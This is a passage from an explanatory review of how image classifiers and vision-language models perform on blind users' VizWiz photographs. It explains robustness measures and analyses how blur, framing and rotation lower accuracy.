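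Wording had a smaller effect. Blind people often describe things by touch, so the team compared CLIP's accuracy on descriptions that used colour ("yellow mug") and material ("plastic cup"). CLIP was 7.1 points more accurate with colours, which appeared about four times as often as materials in the training captions. Sighted people who write questions for clean-image benchmarks have no reason to avoid colour words, so those benchmarks are unlikely to reveal this weakness.

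Most of the flaws lowered performance no more on disability objects than on other objects, though overexposure did lower it more. So for a photograph of a white cane with a finger over the lens, the total drop in performance is roughly the sum of the drops from the cane and from the finger.

None of the 200 labels in VizWiz-Classification is a disability object, so this cause can't explain any of the gap on VizWiz photographs. It could still matter for VizWiz question answering, where users ask about whatever is in front of them.

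### Effective robustness on 100 image classifiers

The CLIP study shows that accuracy falls, but not whether it falls by a predictable amount. If a model's score on web photographs predicted its score on blind users' photographs, testing on both would add little to the choice of a model. To investigate this, Akbarian Bafghi and Gurari (2023) built VizWiz-Classification, described in *A New Dataset Based on Images Taken by Blind People*, and used it to test 100 models that classify pictures into ImageNet's categories. ImageNet is a large collection of web pictures sorted into 1,000 categories, and for years it was the standard test for image classifiers.

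The dataset draws on about 39,000 VizWiz photographs, whose crowd-written captions were searched for names of ImageNet categories. A photograph was kept if at least two of its five captions named the same category. Three workers then marked which objects they could see, and a label was kept if two of them agreed. The final dataset has 8,900 photographs in 200 categories. Because many pictures show several objects, a model's answer counted as correct if it matched any of the picture's labels. Since people could name something in every picture, the dataset leaves out the unanswerable part of VizWiz and tests only whether a model can recognise what a person can.

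The average model scored 35.9 points lower on this dataset than on ImageNet. To find out which models lost more or less than expected, the study used effective robustness. The calculation has three steps:

1. Plot each model as a point, with its accuracy on the ordinary test across and its accuracy on the shifted test up.
2. Draw the straight line that fits the points best. The line gives the expected accuracy on the shifted test for any accuracy on the ordinary one.
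3. Subtract the expected accuracy from the actual accuracy.

In symbols, if *A* is a model's accuracy on the ordinary test, *B* its accuracy on the shifted test, and the line has slope *a* and intercept *b*,

effective robustness = *B* − (*aA* + *b*)

Akbarian Bafghi and Gurari published the scores of all 100 models, and the best-fitting line through them is roughly

VizWiz-Classification accuracy = 0.793 × ImageNet accuracy − 20.4

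ConvNeXt-B and ViT-B/8 both scored 85.8% on ImageNet, so the line predicts 47.6% on VizWiz-Classification for each. ConvNeXt-B scored 53.5%, an effective robustness of +5.9 points, while ViT-B/8 scored 45.1%, an effective robustness of −2.5 points. Someone choosing between them by ImageNet score alone would have had an even chance of picking the one that is 8.4 points worse on blind users' photographs.

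Models that are more accurate on ImageNet tend to be more accurate on VizWiz-Classification, with a correlation of about 0.92 across the 100 models (1 would be a perfect straight-line relationship). The correlation is this high largely because the set includes weak models, some of which score below 60% on ImageNet and do badly on both datasets. Among the 27 models that score at least 80% on ImageNet, it falls to about 0.67. Some drop is expected when the models are more alike, but people choosing a model are usually choosing among the good ones. ResNet-152, an older design, scored 78.3% on ImageNet and 47.5% on VizWiz-Classification, while a version of EfficientNet-B7 scored 84.7% on ImageNet but only 45.0% on VizWiz-Classification.

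The study sorted its models into three groups.

| Group | Models | Average effective robustness |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on much more data than ImageNet | 10 | +3.7 |
| Trained with methods meant to improve robustness | 60 | +0.1 |
| Standard training | 30 | −1.3 |

Extra data helped, but special training methods on average did not. Akbarian Bafghi and Gurari write that all the models with more data lie above the line, but by their published scores one of these models, ViT-B/8, lies below it. The best model, VOLO, scored 57.2% without extra data, about 8.6 points above the line.

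These are classifiers from 2022 and earlier, and they name objects instead of answering questions. The group trained on more data had an advantage, and current VLMs train on far more images than any of these classifiers did. That gives some reason to expect that current VLMs lose less on such photographs, but it doesn't show how much less.

### How much the flaws cost these classifiers

Akbarian Bafghi and Gurari compared each model's accuracy on photographs labeled with a flaw with its accuracy on photographs labeled "no flaw." Accuracy averaged 10.3 points lower on the flawed photographs.

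| Flaw | Photographs | Average loss compared with "no flaw" photographs |
|---|---|---|
| Too dark | 287 | 5.3 points |
| Blur | 2,528 | 6.0 points |
| Bad framing | 3,755 | 7.5 points |
| Too bright | 320 | 11.1 points |
| Needs rotating | 1,112 | 14.6 points |
| Something blocking the view | 169 | 17.5 points |

Blur again hurts performance less than its reputation suggests, and rotation hurts it more. The 6-point loss for blur is larger than the 1-point loss in the CLIP regression on nearly the same photographs, probably because the regression tries to separate blur from other flaws. Blurred photographs are often badly framed or tilted as well, and the plain comparison attributes the combined loss to blur. The models were also different. Akbarian Bafghi and Gurari warn against firm conclusions about the three rarest flaws.

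The 10.3-point difference is also likely to be an underestimate, because the clean and flawed sets overlap. Of the 7,147 photographs with quality labels, 3,949 count as clean and 5,193 as flawed. These add up to 9,142, so at least 1,995 photographs must be in both sets. That is more than a third of the flawed set, and it brings the two averages closer together.

Even so, the flaws can't account for most of the drop from ImageNet. Across all the photographs, the models scored 35.9 points lower than on ImageNet, and they still scored 31.6 points lower on the photographs that count as clean. The 100 classifiers also did slightly worse on ObjectNet than on VizWiz-Classification, by 3.4 points on average. ObjectNet consists of photographs that paid workers took of household objects in unusual positions, from unusual angles and against unusual backgrounds. Sighted photographers can therefore produce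 pictures that are just as hard for these models by not taking the kind of picture that people put on the web.

### How far VizWiz is from VQA 2.0

Image classification leaves out the question, and VizWiz's questions are unusual, as well as its images. *FRAMES-VQA* (Huang, Maneechotesuwan and colleagues, 2025) measured how far nine other question-answering datasets differ from VQA 2.0 in both images and questions.

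Their main measure is the Mahalanobis distance, which counts how unusual something is compared with a reference collection. They first turned every VQA 2.0 training example into a list of numbers with an encoder, and worked out the average list and how much the numbers vary around it. The distance of a new example *z* from the average *μ* is then

distance = √((*z* − *μ*)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (*z* − *μ*))

where Σ records how much each number varies and how the numbers vary together. Suppose that two unrelated numbers describe each picture, with standard deviations of 2 and 10 in VQA 2.0, and that a new picture is 6 above average on both. It is 3 standard deviations out on the first number but only 0.6 on the second, so its distance is √(3² + 0.6²), or about 3.1. A plain distance would have treated both differences as equal.

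Huang and colleagues calculated each dataset's distance from VQA 2.0 for images alone, questions alone and the two together. They classed three datasets as far from VQA 2.0: VizWiz, TextVQA (questions about text in pictures) and OK-VQA (questions that need outside knowledge). Of these, only VizWiz had images that were clearly different from VQA 2.0's, and its questions were unusual too. Across the datasets, accuracy tended to fall as distance grew, with a correlation of −0.74 for images and −0.63 for questions.

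Across all the datasets, the team noticed that the pictures furthest from VQA 2.0 tended to have fewer objects, more close-ups and more unfamiliar things. Distance in this sense is therefore not a measure of blur. Because VizWiz is full of close-ups of single products, it would probably be far from VQA 2.0 even if every photograph were sharp.

The team then fine-tuned PaliGemma-3B, a small open VLM from Google, on VQA 2.0 with several methods and tested it on the other datasets without further training. The table shows each version's accuracy.

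| Version of PaliGemma-3B | VQA 2.0 | VizWiz | TextVQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 54.42% | 16.84% | 14.86% |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 86.29% | 22.92% | 42.08% |
| Last layer only | 78.24% | 18.80% | 29.61% |
| Last layer, then the rest | 85.97% | 19.01% | 31.41% |
| Average of old and new weights | 71.36% | 22.41% | 36.98% |
| FTP (limits how far each layer can move) | 81.77% | 25.67% | 49.12% |
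| SPD (holds back only some layers) | 87.39% | 23.05% | 43.56% |

Ordinary fine-tuning added 32 points on VQA 2.0 but only 6 on VizWiz. The same training added 27 points on TextVQA, so distance alone doesn't explain the small gain on VizWiz.

A better explanation is the scoring of unanswerable questions. VQA 2.0 does not teach a model to answer "unanswerable", and a program that gave only that answer would score at least 29% on VizWiz, more than any version in the table. If the ordinary fine-tuned model never gave that answer, and about 34.6% of the questions called for it, its overall score of 22.92% would mean about 35% on the rest. That is still poor, but much better than 22.92%. Huang and colleagues don't report VizWiz accuracy by answer type, so the size of this effect remains a guess.

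### Do VizWiz and clean tests rank models alike?

The *FRAMES-VQA* table can also show how researchers measure agreement between rankings. Spearman's rank correlation compares the positions of the models on two tests and ignores the sizes of the scores. It is 1 if the order is the same, −1 if the order is reversed and about 0 if the two orders are unrelated. With *n* models and *d* the difference between a model's two positions, and no ties,

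ρ = 1 − 6 Σ*d*² / (*n*(*n*² − 1))

The six fine-tuned versions rank as follows.

| Version | Position on VQA 2.0 | Position on VizWiz | *d*² |
|---|---|---|---|
| SPD | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| Last layer, then the rest | 3 | 5 | 4 |
| FTP | 4 | 1 | 9 |
| Last layer only | 5 | 6 | 1 |
| Average of old and new weights | 6 | 4 | 4 |

The squared differences add up to 20, so ρ = 1 − 120/210, or 0.43. The order on VQA 2.0 only weakly predicts the order on VizWiz here. But the order on TextVQA, which consists of web photographs, is the same as on VizWiz, so the rank correlation is 1. Whatever made FTP better on VizWiz also helped on pictures that sighted people took. Someone who compared VizWiz only with VQA 2.0 would have attributed the difference in order to blur. The six versions all come from one model, and some of the VizWiz scores differ by less than a point, so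 the example can't settle how different VLMs compare.

No published study appears to report a rank correlation between VizWiz and clean-image tests for a large set of current VLMs. *VHELM* (2024) comes close. It ran 22 VLMs from six developers on 21 datasets, including VQA 2.0 and VizWiz, with the same prompts and settings and at most 1,000 questions from each dataset. But it pooled those two datasets with two others into a single "visual perception" ranking, based on a model's average chance of beating another model. A model that did well on VQA 2.0 and badly on VizWiz would therefore rank close to one that was average on both. The VHELM team released the raw results, so other researchers could calculate the correlation for these 22 models.

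*PhysBench* (2025), a test of how well VLMs understand the physical world, includes a map of correlations based on ten models' scores on VizWiz, VQA 2.0 and other benchmarks. The map is meant to show how PhysBench relates to those benchmarks, and ten models are too few to estimate a correlation precisely. If the measured correlation between two tests were 0.70, the true value could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.13 to 0.92.

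*When LLaVA Meets Objects* (2026) and *Spectral Heat Flow for Conservative Token Condensation in Vision-Language Models* (2026) both use VizWiz alongside clean-image benchmarks such as VQA 2.0 and MMBench. The papers aim to reduce the computation VLMs need by having them process fewer image tokens. Their results help show whether this lowers a VLM's accuracy, but are much less useful for finding out whether VizWiz ranks VLMs differently than clean-image benchmarks do.

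Studies of other benchmarks suggest what a proper comparison might find. *AgentVQA* (2026), which tests the visual skills that software agents need, compared current models on several benchmarks under the same conditions. Its model rankings had a correlation of 0.67 with those on MMMU-Pro and 0.44 with those on a test of chart reading. Across 12 models, rankings on its spatial planning section had a correlation of 0.895 with those on a separate interactive test of a similar skill. Rankings agreed more closely when the tests required similar skills. The two lower correlations partly reflect noise, because the study used only 250 questions each from MMMU-Pro and the chart-reading test.

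*Resampling Benchmark for Efficient Comprehensive Evaluation of Large Vision-Language Models* (2025) compares how models rank on each benchmark with their average ranking over many benchmarks. Rankings on broad tests such as MMBench agreed well with the average, while rankings on tests of reading documents, charts and book covers agreed less. Nearly half of the answerable VizWiz questions require reading text, compared with about 6% in VQA 2.0, so VizWiz may well rank vision-language models differently from VQA 2.0 for that reason alone.

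### Looking for hidden abilities with factor analysis

Rank correlations compare two tests at a time, while factor analysis takes many tests together and looks for a few hidden abilities that would explain which results rise and fall together. The psychologist Charles Spearman developed it in 1904 to study human intelligence. Suppose pupils who do well in algebra also tend to do well in geometry, and those who do well in French tend to do well in German, but the two pairs of subjects are only weakly related. Two hidden abilities might then explain the four marks. The analysis finds these groupings from the marks alone, and the researcher then names them.

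Tiong, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *What Are We Measuring When We Evaluate Large Vision-Language Models?*, applied the method to VLMs. They fine-tuned four models separately on each of 23 training tasks, then tested every version and the original models on 29 tasks, which gave 2,784 results. They rescaled the results so that 0 meant no improvement over the original model and 1 meant the improvement from the best training task. Each test then had a profile of which training tasks helped and by how much. Two tests with similar profiles presumably draw on similar abilities.

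The model behind the analysis treats the profile *a* of each test as

*a* = *Wh* + *μ* + *ε*

Here *W* describes how much each kind of training contributes to each hidden factor, *h* describes how much the test depends on each factor, *μ* is the average profile and *ε* is noise. The entries of *h* are called loadings. A loading close to 1 or −1 means the factor strongly affects the test, and one close to 0 means it has little effect.

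Scores on most captioning and question-answering tests rose and fell together, which the team took as a sign of general ability. They removed this shared part and found six further factors. One grouped the captioning tests and another reflected spatial reasoning. Two separated reading text from reasoning, and these are the most relevant to VizWiz, since scores on a reading test and a reasoning test moved in opposite directions. The remaining two mostly separated free-answer tests from multiple-choice tests, a difference in format rather than in what a model can see.

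Answer length also had a strong influence. Training on tasks with short answers helped most on tests with short answers, even when the content was quite different. VizWiz and VQA 2.0 both expect an answer of a word or two and use the same scoring formula. A strong correlation between them could therefore come partly from models having learned to answer briefly, and would not prove that the two tests require the same visual ability.

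VizWiz was not among the 29 tests, and no published factor analysis of VLMs appears to include it. If someone added it, the most informative figure would be its communality, the share of a test's variation that the common factors explain. Tiong and colleagues built their own test, OLIVE, from varied instructions meant to resemble those of real users. Its communality was 0.4, and they argue that it measures something few other tests do. A low communality for VizWiz would support the same claim about it, though noise in the scores also lowers communality. The analysis would need to treat answerable and unanswerable questions as separate tests to be convincing, because a model can be good at one and bad at the other.

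The factors also did not carry over equally well to every model. For each of the four models, Tiong and colleagues found the factors with the other three and tried to reconstruct its results. This worked well for MiniGPT-4 and mPLUG-Owl, with errors of about 14 and 16, but the error was 63 for LLaVA and 86 for BLIP-2, the most thoroughly trained. The error for LLaVA was much lower when they left BLIP-2 out. So a structure found in weak models may not hold for stronger ones, and all four are far behind the VLMs of 2026.

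### One difference in scores, many possible causes

In the PhysBench data, LLaVA-1.5-7B scores 78.5% on VQA 2.0 and 50.0% on VizWiz. As with the older models that Cao and colleagues tested, we can't tell from these scores how much of the gap comes from image quality. Testing more models doesn't help, because the benchmarks also differ in other ways, and those differences are the same for every model.

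Scoring can also produce a gap. Huang and colleagues also tested LLaVA-7B, which scored 3.27% on VQA 2.0 before fine-tuning and 72.49% after training on a tenth of the data. The low initial score is more likely due to the model answering in sentences, where the scoring formula expects a word or two, than to an inability to see the pictures. If a model's answering style matches the expected answers better on one dataset than on another, its scores will differ for reasons unrelated to the photographs.

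Labels for each photograph make it possible to partly separate the effect of flaws such as blur from other differences between the collections, as the regression on CLIP's answers and the comparison of clean and flawed photographs in VizWiz-Classification show. Blur varies within a collection of blind users' photographs, so researchers can estimate its effect there. But every picture in VizWiz comes from a blind person and almost none in COCO does, so these datasets can't show whether a blind person's sharp, well-framed photograph is harder for a model than a sighted person's photograph of the same thing. The effect of the flaws is easier to measure, and a study of product photographs that blind people took comes closer to measuring it by comparing clear and flawed pictures of the same kind of object.

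## Clear and flawed photographs from the same group of photographers

In *It's trained by non-disabled people*, Garg, Morgan and colleagues (2026) tested four VLMs on clear and flawed VizWiz photographs of packaged products such as food, medicine and cleaning supplies. The best model correctly named 98.5% of the products in clear photographs and 74.9% in flawed ones.

### Choosing the photographs and checking the answers

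The team started with 23,431 VizWiz photographs that crowd workers had already described and labelled for quality. They kept the 14,398 in which workers had noticed text and at most two of the five workers had given up on describing the picture. A photograph counted as clear if at least four workers ticked "no issues" and no flaw got more than one vote. It counted as flawed if at least four workers reported the same flaw.

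Four researchers then kept the photographs from both groups that showed a single packaged product. They dropped books, clothing, banknotes and other things they could not reliably identify, which left 729 clear and 1,696 flawed photographs. For each one, a researcher wrote down the product, the brand and the variety, for example "kidney beans", "Great Value" and "light red", and a second researcher checked the entry. They could search online for pictures of the packaging. If they still could not identify the product, they removed the photograph. This removed about a third of the flawed photographs, leaving 1,130.

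Garg and colleagues gave all 1,859 photographs to OpenAI's GPT-4.1, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, Meta's Llama 3.2 90B and the Allen Institute for AI's Molmo 72B, and prompted each model to identify the product, brand and variety. They marked the resulting 7,436 captions by hand, because automatic measures compare wording with a reference text and can give a high score to a caption that names the wrong product. They accepted misspellings and synonyms such as "soft drink" for "soda". A caption failed if it missed the brand or variety, or contained a serious error, such as describing a 12-ounce can as a 12-pack.

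The markers saw the captions in random order and did not know which model had written each one. On a trial set of 200 captions, their agreement was 0.859 on Krippendorff's alpha, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. This marking avoids the main weakness of the VizWiz formula, which tends to penalise specific answers.

### What the flaws cost

The table gives the share of products each model named correctly. The row for all flawed photographs includes 87 with less common problems, such as a hand over the label, which are not shown separately.

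| Photographs | Number | GPT-4.1 | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Llama 3.2 90B | Molmo 72B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear | 729 | 98.5% | 95.7% | 86.1% | 86.8% |
| All flawed | 1,130 | 74.9% | 71.7% | 44.1% | 36.1% |
| Blur only | 143 | 78.3% | 79.0% | 49.7% | 51.7% |
| Bad framing only | 250 | 83.6% | 76.4% | 55.6% | 49.6% |
| Rotation only | 55 | 89.1% | 87.3% | 70.9% | 34.5% |
| Blur and bad framing | 242 | 71.1% | 67.8% | 36.4% | 35.5% |
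| Blur and rotation | 75 | 57.3% | 66.7% | 36.0% | 18.7% |
| Bad framing and rotation | 146 | 77.4% | 70.5% | 47.3% | 28.1% |
| All three | 132 | 63.6% | 65.2% | 27.3% | 15.9% |

GPT-4.1 got 11 of the 729 clear photographs wrong and 284 of the 1,130 flawed ones. A photograph is therefore not hard for this model just because a blind person took it. Image classifiers from 2022 and earlier, by contrast, scored about 32 points lower on blind users' clear photographs than on ImageNet, and flaws lowered their scores comparatively little further. The tasks differ, but newer models seem to have largely overcome the unfamiliar look of these photographs, with most of the remaining errors occurring on flawed ones.

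Most flawed photographs (59%) had more than one flaw, and GPT-4.1 was right on 69.4% of those, compared with 82.8% of the photographs with a single flaw.

Results on clear photographs also give a poor idea of how far apart the models are on flawed ones. GPT-4.1 led Llama by 12 points on clear photographs and by 31 on flawed ones. Molmo beat Llama by only five pictures on clear photographs, but Llama led by 8 points on flawed ones. GPT-4.1 stayed ahead of Gemini overall, but its lead depended on the type of flaw. When the groups in the table are combined, GPT-4.1 correctly named 82.3% of the 451 photographs that were badly framed or rotated but not blurred, and Gemini 75.8%. On the 592 blurred photographs, GPT-4.1 scored 69.4% and Gemini 69.8%, so someone whose photographs are mostly blurred would have had no reason to prefer GPT-4.1.

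The wrong captions often described a plausible product in detail. In their conference slides, Garg and colleagues show a photograph of devil's food cake mix that GPT-4.1 captioned as frozen Stouffer's lasagna and Gemini captioned as dry cat food. The prompt probably made such captions look more certain than they should have, because it told the models not to mention blur or a partly visible object.

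### Turning the regression into probabilities

Garg and colleagues also fitted a logistic regression for each model. This method does not add and subtract percentages directly. It works with the odds, which are the probability of a correct answer divided by the probability of a wrong one, and takes their logarithm. If *x* is the resulting number, the probability of a correct answer is

*p* = 1 / (1 + e^(−*x*))

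For GPT-4.1, *x* is 4.107 for a photograph without blur, bad framing or rotation, which gives a probability of 98.4%. Blur alone lowers *x* by 2.783 to 1.324, and the probability to 79.0%. Bad framing alone lowers *x* by 2.497 and the probability to 83.3%, and rotation alone lowers *x* by 2.007 and the probability to 89.1%.

In the study, blur lowered GPT-4.1's odds of writing a correct caption by 93.8%, from about 61 correct captions for every wrong one to fewer than 4. The 93.8% is easy to misread as a drop in accuracy, which fell by 19 points.

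When a photograph has two flaws, the regression subtracts both numbers and adds an interaction term, which corrects for how the flaws combine. For blur and bad framing the interaction is +2.041, so *x* = 4.107 − 2.783 − 2.497 + 2.041 = 0.867 (using unrounded values), or 70.4%. The next table compares the full regression for GPT-4.1 with two simpler predictions, one that leaves out the interaction terms and one that subtracts the percentage-point drop from each flaw alone.

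| Flaws | Full regression | Without interaction terms | Points subtracted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blur and bad framing | 70.4% | 23.6% | 63.9% |
| Blur and rotation | 56.8% | 33.6% | 69.7% |
| Bad framing and rotation | 77.8% | 40.2% | 74.0% |
| All three | 63.1% | 4.0% | 54.6% |

A positive interaction therefore means that a second flaw lowers the log-odds by less than it would on its own, not that it helps. Garg and colleagues suggest that once a photograph is bad enough, more damage makes little difference. That may be true of Molmo, which was right on only about a third of photographs with blur and bad framing, but GPT-4.1 was still right on 70%, so its accuracy could have dropped much further.

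The choice of photographs probably contributed too, because a photograph with two flaws stayed in the study only if a researcher could still work out what the product was. That rule must have removed many of the worst combinations and made combined flaws look milder.

The sign of an interaction also depends on the scale. For GPT-4.1, the interaction term for blur and rotation is positive (+0.956, though not statistically significant). But in percentage points of accuracy, the scale that matters to a user, the two flaws together lowered performance by about 13 points more than the sum of their separate effects. Only 75 photographs had exactly this pair of flaws, so the size of the difference is uncertain.

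In the regressions, blur hurt GPT-4.1 and Llama most, bad framing hurt Gemini most, and rotation hurt Molmo most. But each regression has eight coefficients for the eight possible combinations of the three flaws, so it only restates the accuracy in each group and does not control for differences between the products.

### How far the two groups are comparable

The researchers could identify every product in the test, so the models' losses on flawed photographs can't be explained by pictures that contain no answer. But four researchers spent more than three months on the photographs, with crowd workers' descriptions and a search engine to help, while the models got one attempt. Garg and colleagues did not measure how many products an ordinary sighted person would name from a quick look. They had found that crowd workers' descriptions did not always identify the product correctly, so a person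 working at normal speed would not have scored 100% either.

The clear and flawed photographs also show different products. About 47% of the clear photographs show a rounded label, as on a can, compared with 29% of the flawed ones. Large panels of text, such as nutrition information, appear in 5% of the clear photographs and 12% of the flawed ones. These two differences hardly affect GPT-4.1's accuracy, which would be about 75.4% instead of 74.9% on the flawed photographs if they had the same mix of labels and panels as the clear ones.

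Other differences, which the study did not record, could matter more. Small packages with small print may be harder both to photograph well and to read. People with some remaining sight may take more of the clear pictures and ask about different things, but VizWiz does not link photographs to individuals.

One pair of photographs in the study comes close to a controlled comparison. Both show the same kind of box of Mucinex, a cough medicine, blurred and turned by 90 degrees. All four models failed on the first photograph, which cuts off half of the "M", but three of the four were right on the second, where the "M" is complete. A single pair proves little, but many such pairs would remove the doubt that differences in accuracy come from the products shown rather than the flaws in the photographs.

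The comparison leaves out photographs of middling quality. Of the 14,398 photographs that passed the first filter, 6,367 (44%) were neither clear enough for one group nor flawed enough for the other. GPT-4.1's 24-point loss is therefore the difference between two extremes, and a slightly blurred photograph probably causes a smaller loss. Garg and colleagues also recorded each flaw only as present or absent, because a picture with five votes for blur is not necessarily more blurred than one with two. Their data can't show at what point blur begins to lower performance.

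The excluded photographs at the bottom of the range have the opposite effect. The team removed about 566 flawed photographs because nobody could confirm the product. If the team had kept them and GPT-4.1 had named none of the products correctly, its accuracy on the flawed group would have been about 50%. That is a lower bound, since the model may have named some of them correctly. The 74.9% is best read as accuracy on clearly flawed photographs in which a patient person could still identify the product.

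### Why blur costs so much here

In the CLIP regression, blur lowered the score by only 1 point on VizWiz photographs, whereas it lowered GPT-4.1's score by 19 points on photographs of products. The choice of photographs can't explain this difference, because both studies kept only pictures that people could identify. A more likely explanation is that the tasks need different details, since CLIP had to recognise that something was a bottle, while GPT-4.1 had to read the label to tell what was in it.

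Blur mixes each point of a picture with its neighbours, so it destroys small details first. If it smears every point over 10 pixels, a can 600 pixels wide keeps its shape and colour, and a brand name in letters 200 pixels high stays readable. But the flavour, printed in letters 12 pixels high with strokes 2 pixels wide, turns into a grey band.

The models' mistakes fit this pattern. Llama correctly read the brand Great Value on a blurred can of kidney beans but described the can as tomato soup. On a blurred box of Chewy Lemonhead & Friends, it recognised the sweets as Lemonhead but missed "& Friends" and "chewy". Both captions failed here, though they would have passed a test that required only the kind of object.

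Experiments on letter shapes in *Reading ≠ Seeing* (2026), a test of how well VLMs perceive typography, support the explanation. Gemini 3 Flash scored 66.7% on clean images, the best of the three models tested, and lost 17.3 points when the images were blurred. Recognition of the letters' colour stayed above 90% even under severe damage. A weaker model, Qwen3-VL-8B, scored between 46% and 53% in every condition. The study concludes that the better models rely on fine detail and so can lose more accuracy when images are damaged.

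The product photographs do not show that trade-off. GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash were the best models on clear photographs and lost about 24 points on flawed ones, while Llama lost 42 and Molmo 51. A model can identify a package as Tide detergent from only "Tid" and a familiar orange and yellow pattern. Knowledge of products can therefore make up for missing letters, but there is no similar clue for identifying a typeface.

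Knowledge can also lead a model to the wrong answer. One photograph shows a 12-pack of Sprite Zero with the word "Sprite" outside the frame. GPT-4.1 identified it as Dr Pepper Zero, and the other three models as a Pepsi product.

Models that shrink their input make blur look harmless for a different reason. *Believing Is Seeing* (2026), a study of when VLMs trust a picture over their prior knowledge, includes three models that receive every picture at a fixed size of 336 or 224 pixels. Shrinking the picture removed most of the blur or noise that the researchers had added at full size. A photograph 3,000 pixels wide shrinks about thirteenfold to 224 pixels, so a 10-pixel smear becomes smaller than one pixel. But a line of print 40 pixels high becomes 3 pixels high, too small to read even in a perfectly sharp photograph. Blur may therefore barely lower such a model's accuracy on small print,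 because the model could not read the sharp version either.

Coarse recognition also fails when blur is strong enough to hide a large object. *Telling Is Not Seeing* (2026) compares models and people at naming the object in blurred greyscale photographs, with only 16 kinds of object to choose from. Seven models, including the three frontier models in the study, lost as much accuracy as the people did, and no model tolerated more blur than people. VizWiz-Classification contains few pictures with blur that strong.

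Researchers disagree about whether more training would help. Garg and colleagues suspect that VLMs learn mostly from sharp pictures and so never learn to handle blurred ones. *Response Wide Shut?* (2025), a study of basic visual skills, describes VLMs as fairly robust to many common kinds of image damage, presumably because their training data is full of them. Neither study tested its explanation by changing the training data. Both could be partly right if training on ordinary web pictures teaches a model to recognise a blurred dog but not to read a blurred ingredient list.

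If blur mainly affects the reading of small print, how much it lowers scores on a benchmark depends on what the questions ask. Suppose that blur lowers scores by 20 points on questions that require reading and by 1 point on all others, which is close to the figures for GPT-4.1 and CLIP. Reading is needed for 45.33% of answerable VizWiz questions and 5.72% of VQA 2.0's, so the same blur would lower the overall score by about 9.6 points on VizWiz's mix of questions and 2.1 points on VQA 2.0's. This is only an illustration, because not all reading involves small print and the two figures come from very different models. But it shows that blurring VQA 2.0's pictures would greatly underestimate how much blur lowers scores on blind users' questions. *Diagnosing Visual Ignorance in Vision-Language Models* (2026) gives another reason to expect this. On twelve benchmarks, many of the models' answers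 stayed the same even when the blur was too strong for anyone to make out the objects' outlines.

### Text that is sideways or upside down

Rotation allows a much cleaner test than blur because software can rotate a photograph by 90 or 180 degrees without losing information. Maina, Ivetta and colleagues (2025) used this in *ROSA* to separate the effect of orientation from that of everything else in the picture.

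The researchers first interviewed eight blind and low-vision people to find out why text ends up the wrong way round. Each participant, wearing a blindfold, handled twelve everyday objects in four positions and judged whether the text on them was upright. About two thirds of the 384 answers matched what the researchers had expected. The hardest objects were symmetrical ones, such as coffee capsules and square packets of salt, which feel the same whichever way up they are. A hole in a clothing tag or the cap on a toothpaste tube narrowed down the possible orientations but often left more than one. Photographers may therefore rotate text because they have no way of knowing which way up it is, not simply because they are careless with the camera.

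The team chose answerable VizWiz questions that required reading text. In a random sample of 1,270, nearly 20% of the photographs had text rotated by at least 90 degrees. The team took the 945 photographs with upright text and made a copy of each, rotated at random by 90, 180 or 270 degrees. Both versions had the same product, photographer, question and reference answers.

Maina and colleagues also tried a remedy, which works in three steps:

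1. Give the model the photograph in all four orientations, with the same question.
2. Let the model produce several answers for each orientation. Each answer gets a score, which is the probability the model assigned to its first piece of text, multiplied by the probability of the second piece given the first, and so on.
3. Return the answer with the highest score.

If the model reads "cream wheat" from the upright version with probabilities of 0.9 and 0.8 for the two words, the answer scores 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72. A guess from the upside-down version with probabilities of 0.4 and 0.3 scores 0.12, so the method picks the first answer. The method relies on models being more confident when text is upright.

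| Model | Upright | Turned | Turned, with the remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.6 7B | 45.3% | 28.8% | 41.6% |
| Molmo 7B | 51.0% | 35.2% | 48.9% |
| Llama 3.2 11B | 41.0% | 34.1% | 42.3% |
| Qwen2.5-VL 3B | 67.4% | 55.5% | 65.5% |
| PaliGemma 3B, fine-tuned on VizWiz | 60.1% | 50.7% | 59.5% |
| GPT-4o mini | 48.4% | 43.5% | 51.5% |

Rotating the photographs lowered these models' scores by an average of 10.9 points under the VizWiz formula. The study's summary reports an average drop of 7.7 points, based on exact matches for VizWiz photographs and book covers together, but the average calculated from its published scores is about 9.

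Using all four orientations of each photograph recovered most or all of the accuracy lost to rotation, as expected, because the four pictures are the same whichever way up the photograph started. Sampling several answers without turning the picture gained only about 1 point, so the extra attempts alone do not explain the improvement. The loss from rotation therefore reflects a weakness in the models rather than missing information, and an application could recover much of it with more computation. On photographs that were already upright, the same method lowered accuracy for four of the six models, by 0.6 to 3.5 points.

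Blur has no such easy remedy, since no simple operation restores the lost strokes.

Rotation also hurt Molmo most in the study of product photographs. Molmo 72B fell from 86.8% on clear photographs to 34.5% on those whose only flaw was rotation, a loss of 52 points, while GPT-4.1 lost 9. The second group had only 55 photographs, so the exact sizes of these losses are uncertain. The *ROSA* test is also limited because it left out unanswerable photographs and used mostly small models, and Maina and colleagues warn that some of the models may have been trained on VizWiz photographs.

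### Newer models

The 74.9% score came from an April 2025 version of GPT-4.1 and is weak evidence of how well the best models of late 2026 would do. People identified all 1,130 products, so a better model could in principle score close to 100%. No one appears to have published a test of a 2026 frontier model on these photographs, or on any VizWiz photographs.

Recent studies that use VizWiz still test small or older models. *Evaluating Visual Language Models on Visual Grounding for Visually Impaired People* (Azim, Borg and colleagues, 2026) examines whether models base their answers on the right part of the photograph. In a preliminary test on 50 questions, Qwen2.5-VL-3B scored 60.2% and Gemma 3 4B 37.6%.

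For the main test, the team covered up parts of each picture to find which regions affected the answer. They then compared those regions with the ones people had marked, dividing the area the two shared by the total area they covered. A perfect match scores 1, and the two models scored 0.43 and 0.45 on the validation photographs. Such low overlap would be worrying for someone asking about a medicine's dose, but Azim and colleagues caution that the software that divides the picture into regions may have caused the low scores.

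In *Benchmarking and Evaluating Generative Large Vision Language Models Against Traditional OCR*, Mills compared GPT-5 mini and the open model Qwen2-VL with conventional text-recognition programs on VizWiz photographs that contain text. The vision language models did significantly better, though the abstract gives no scores.

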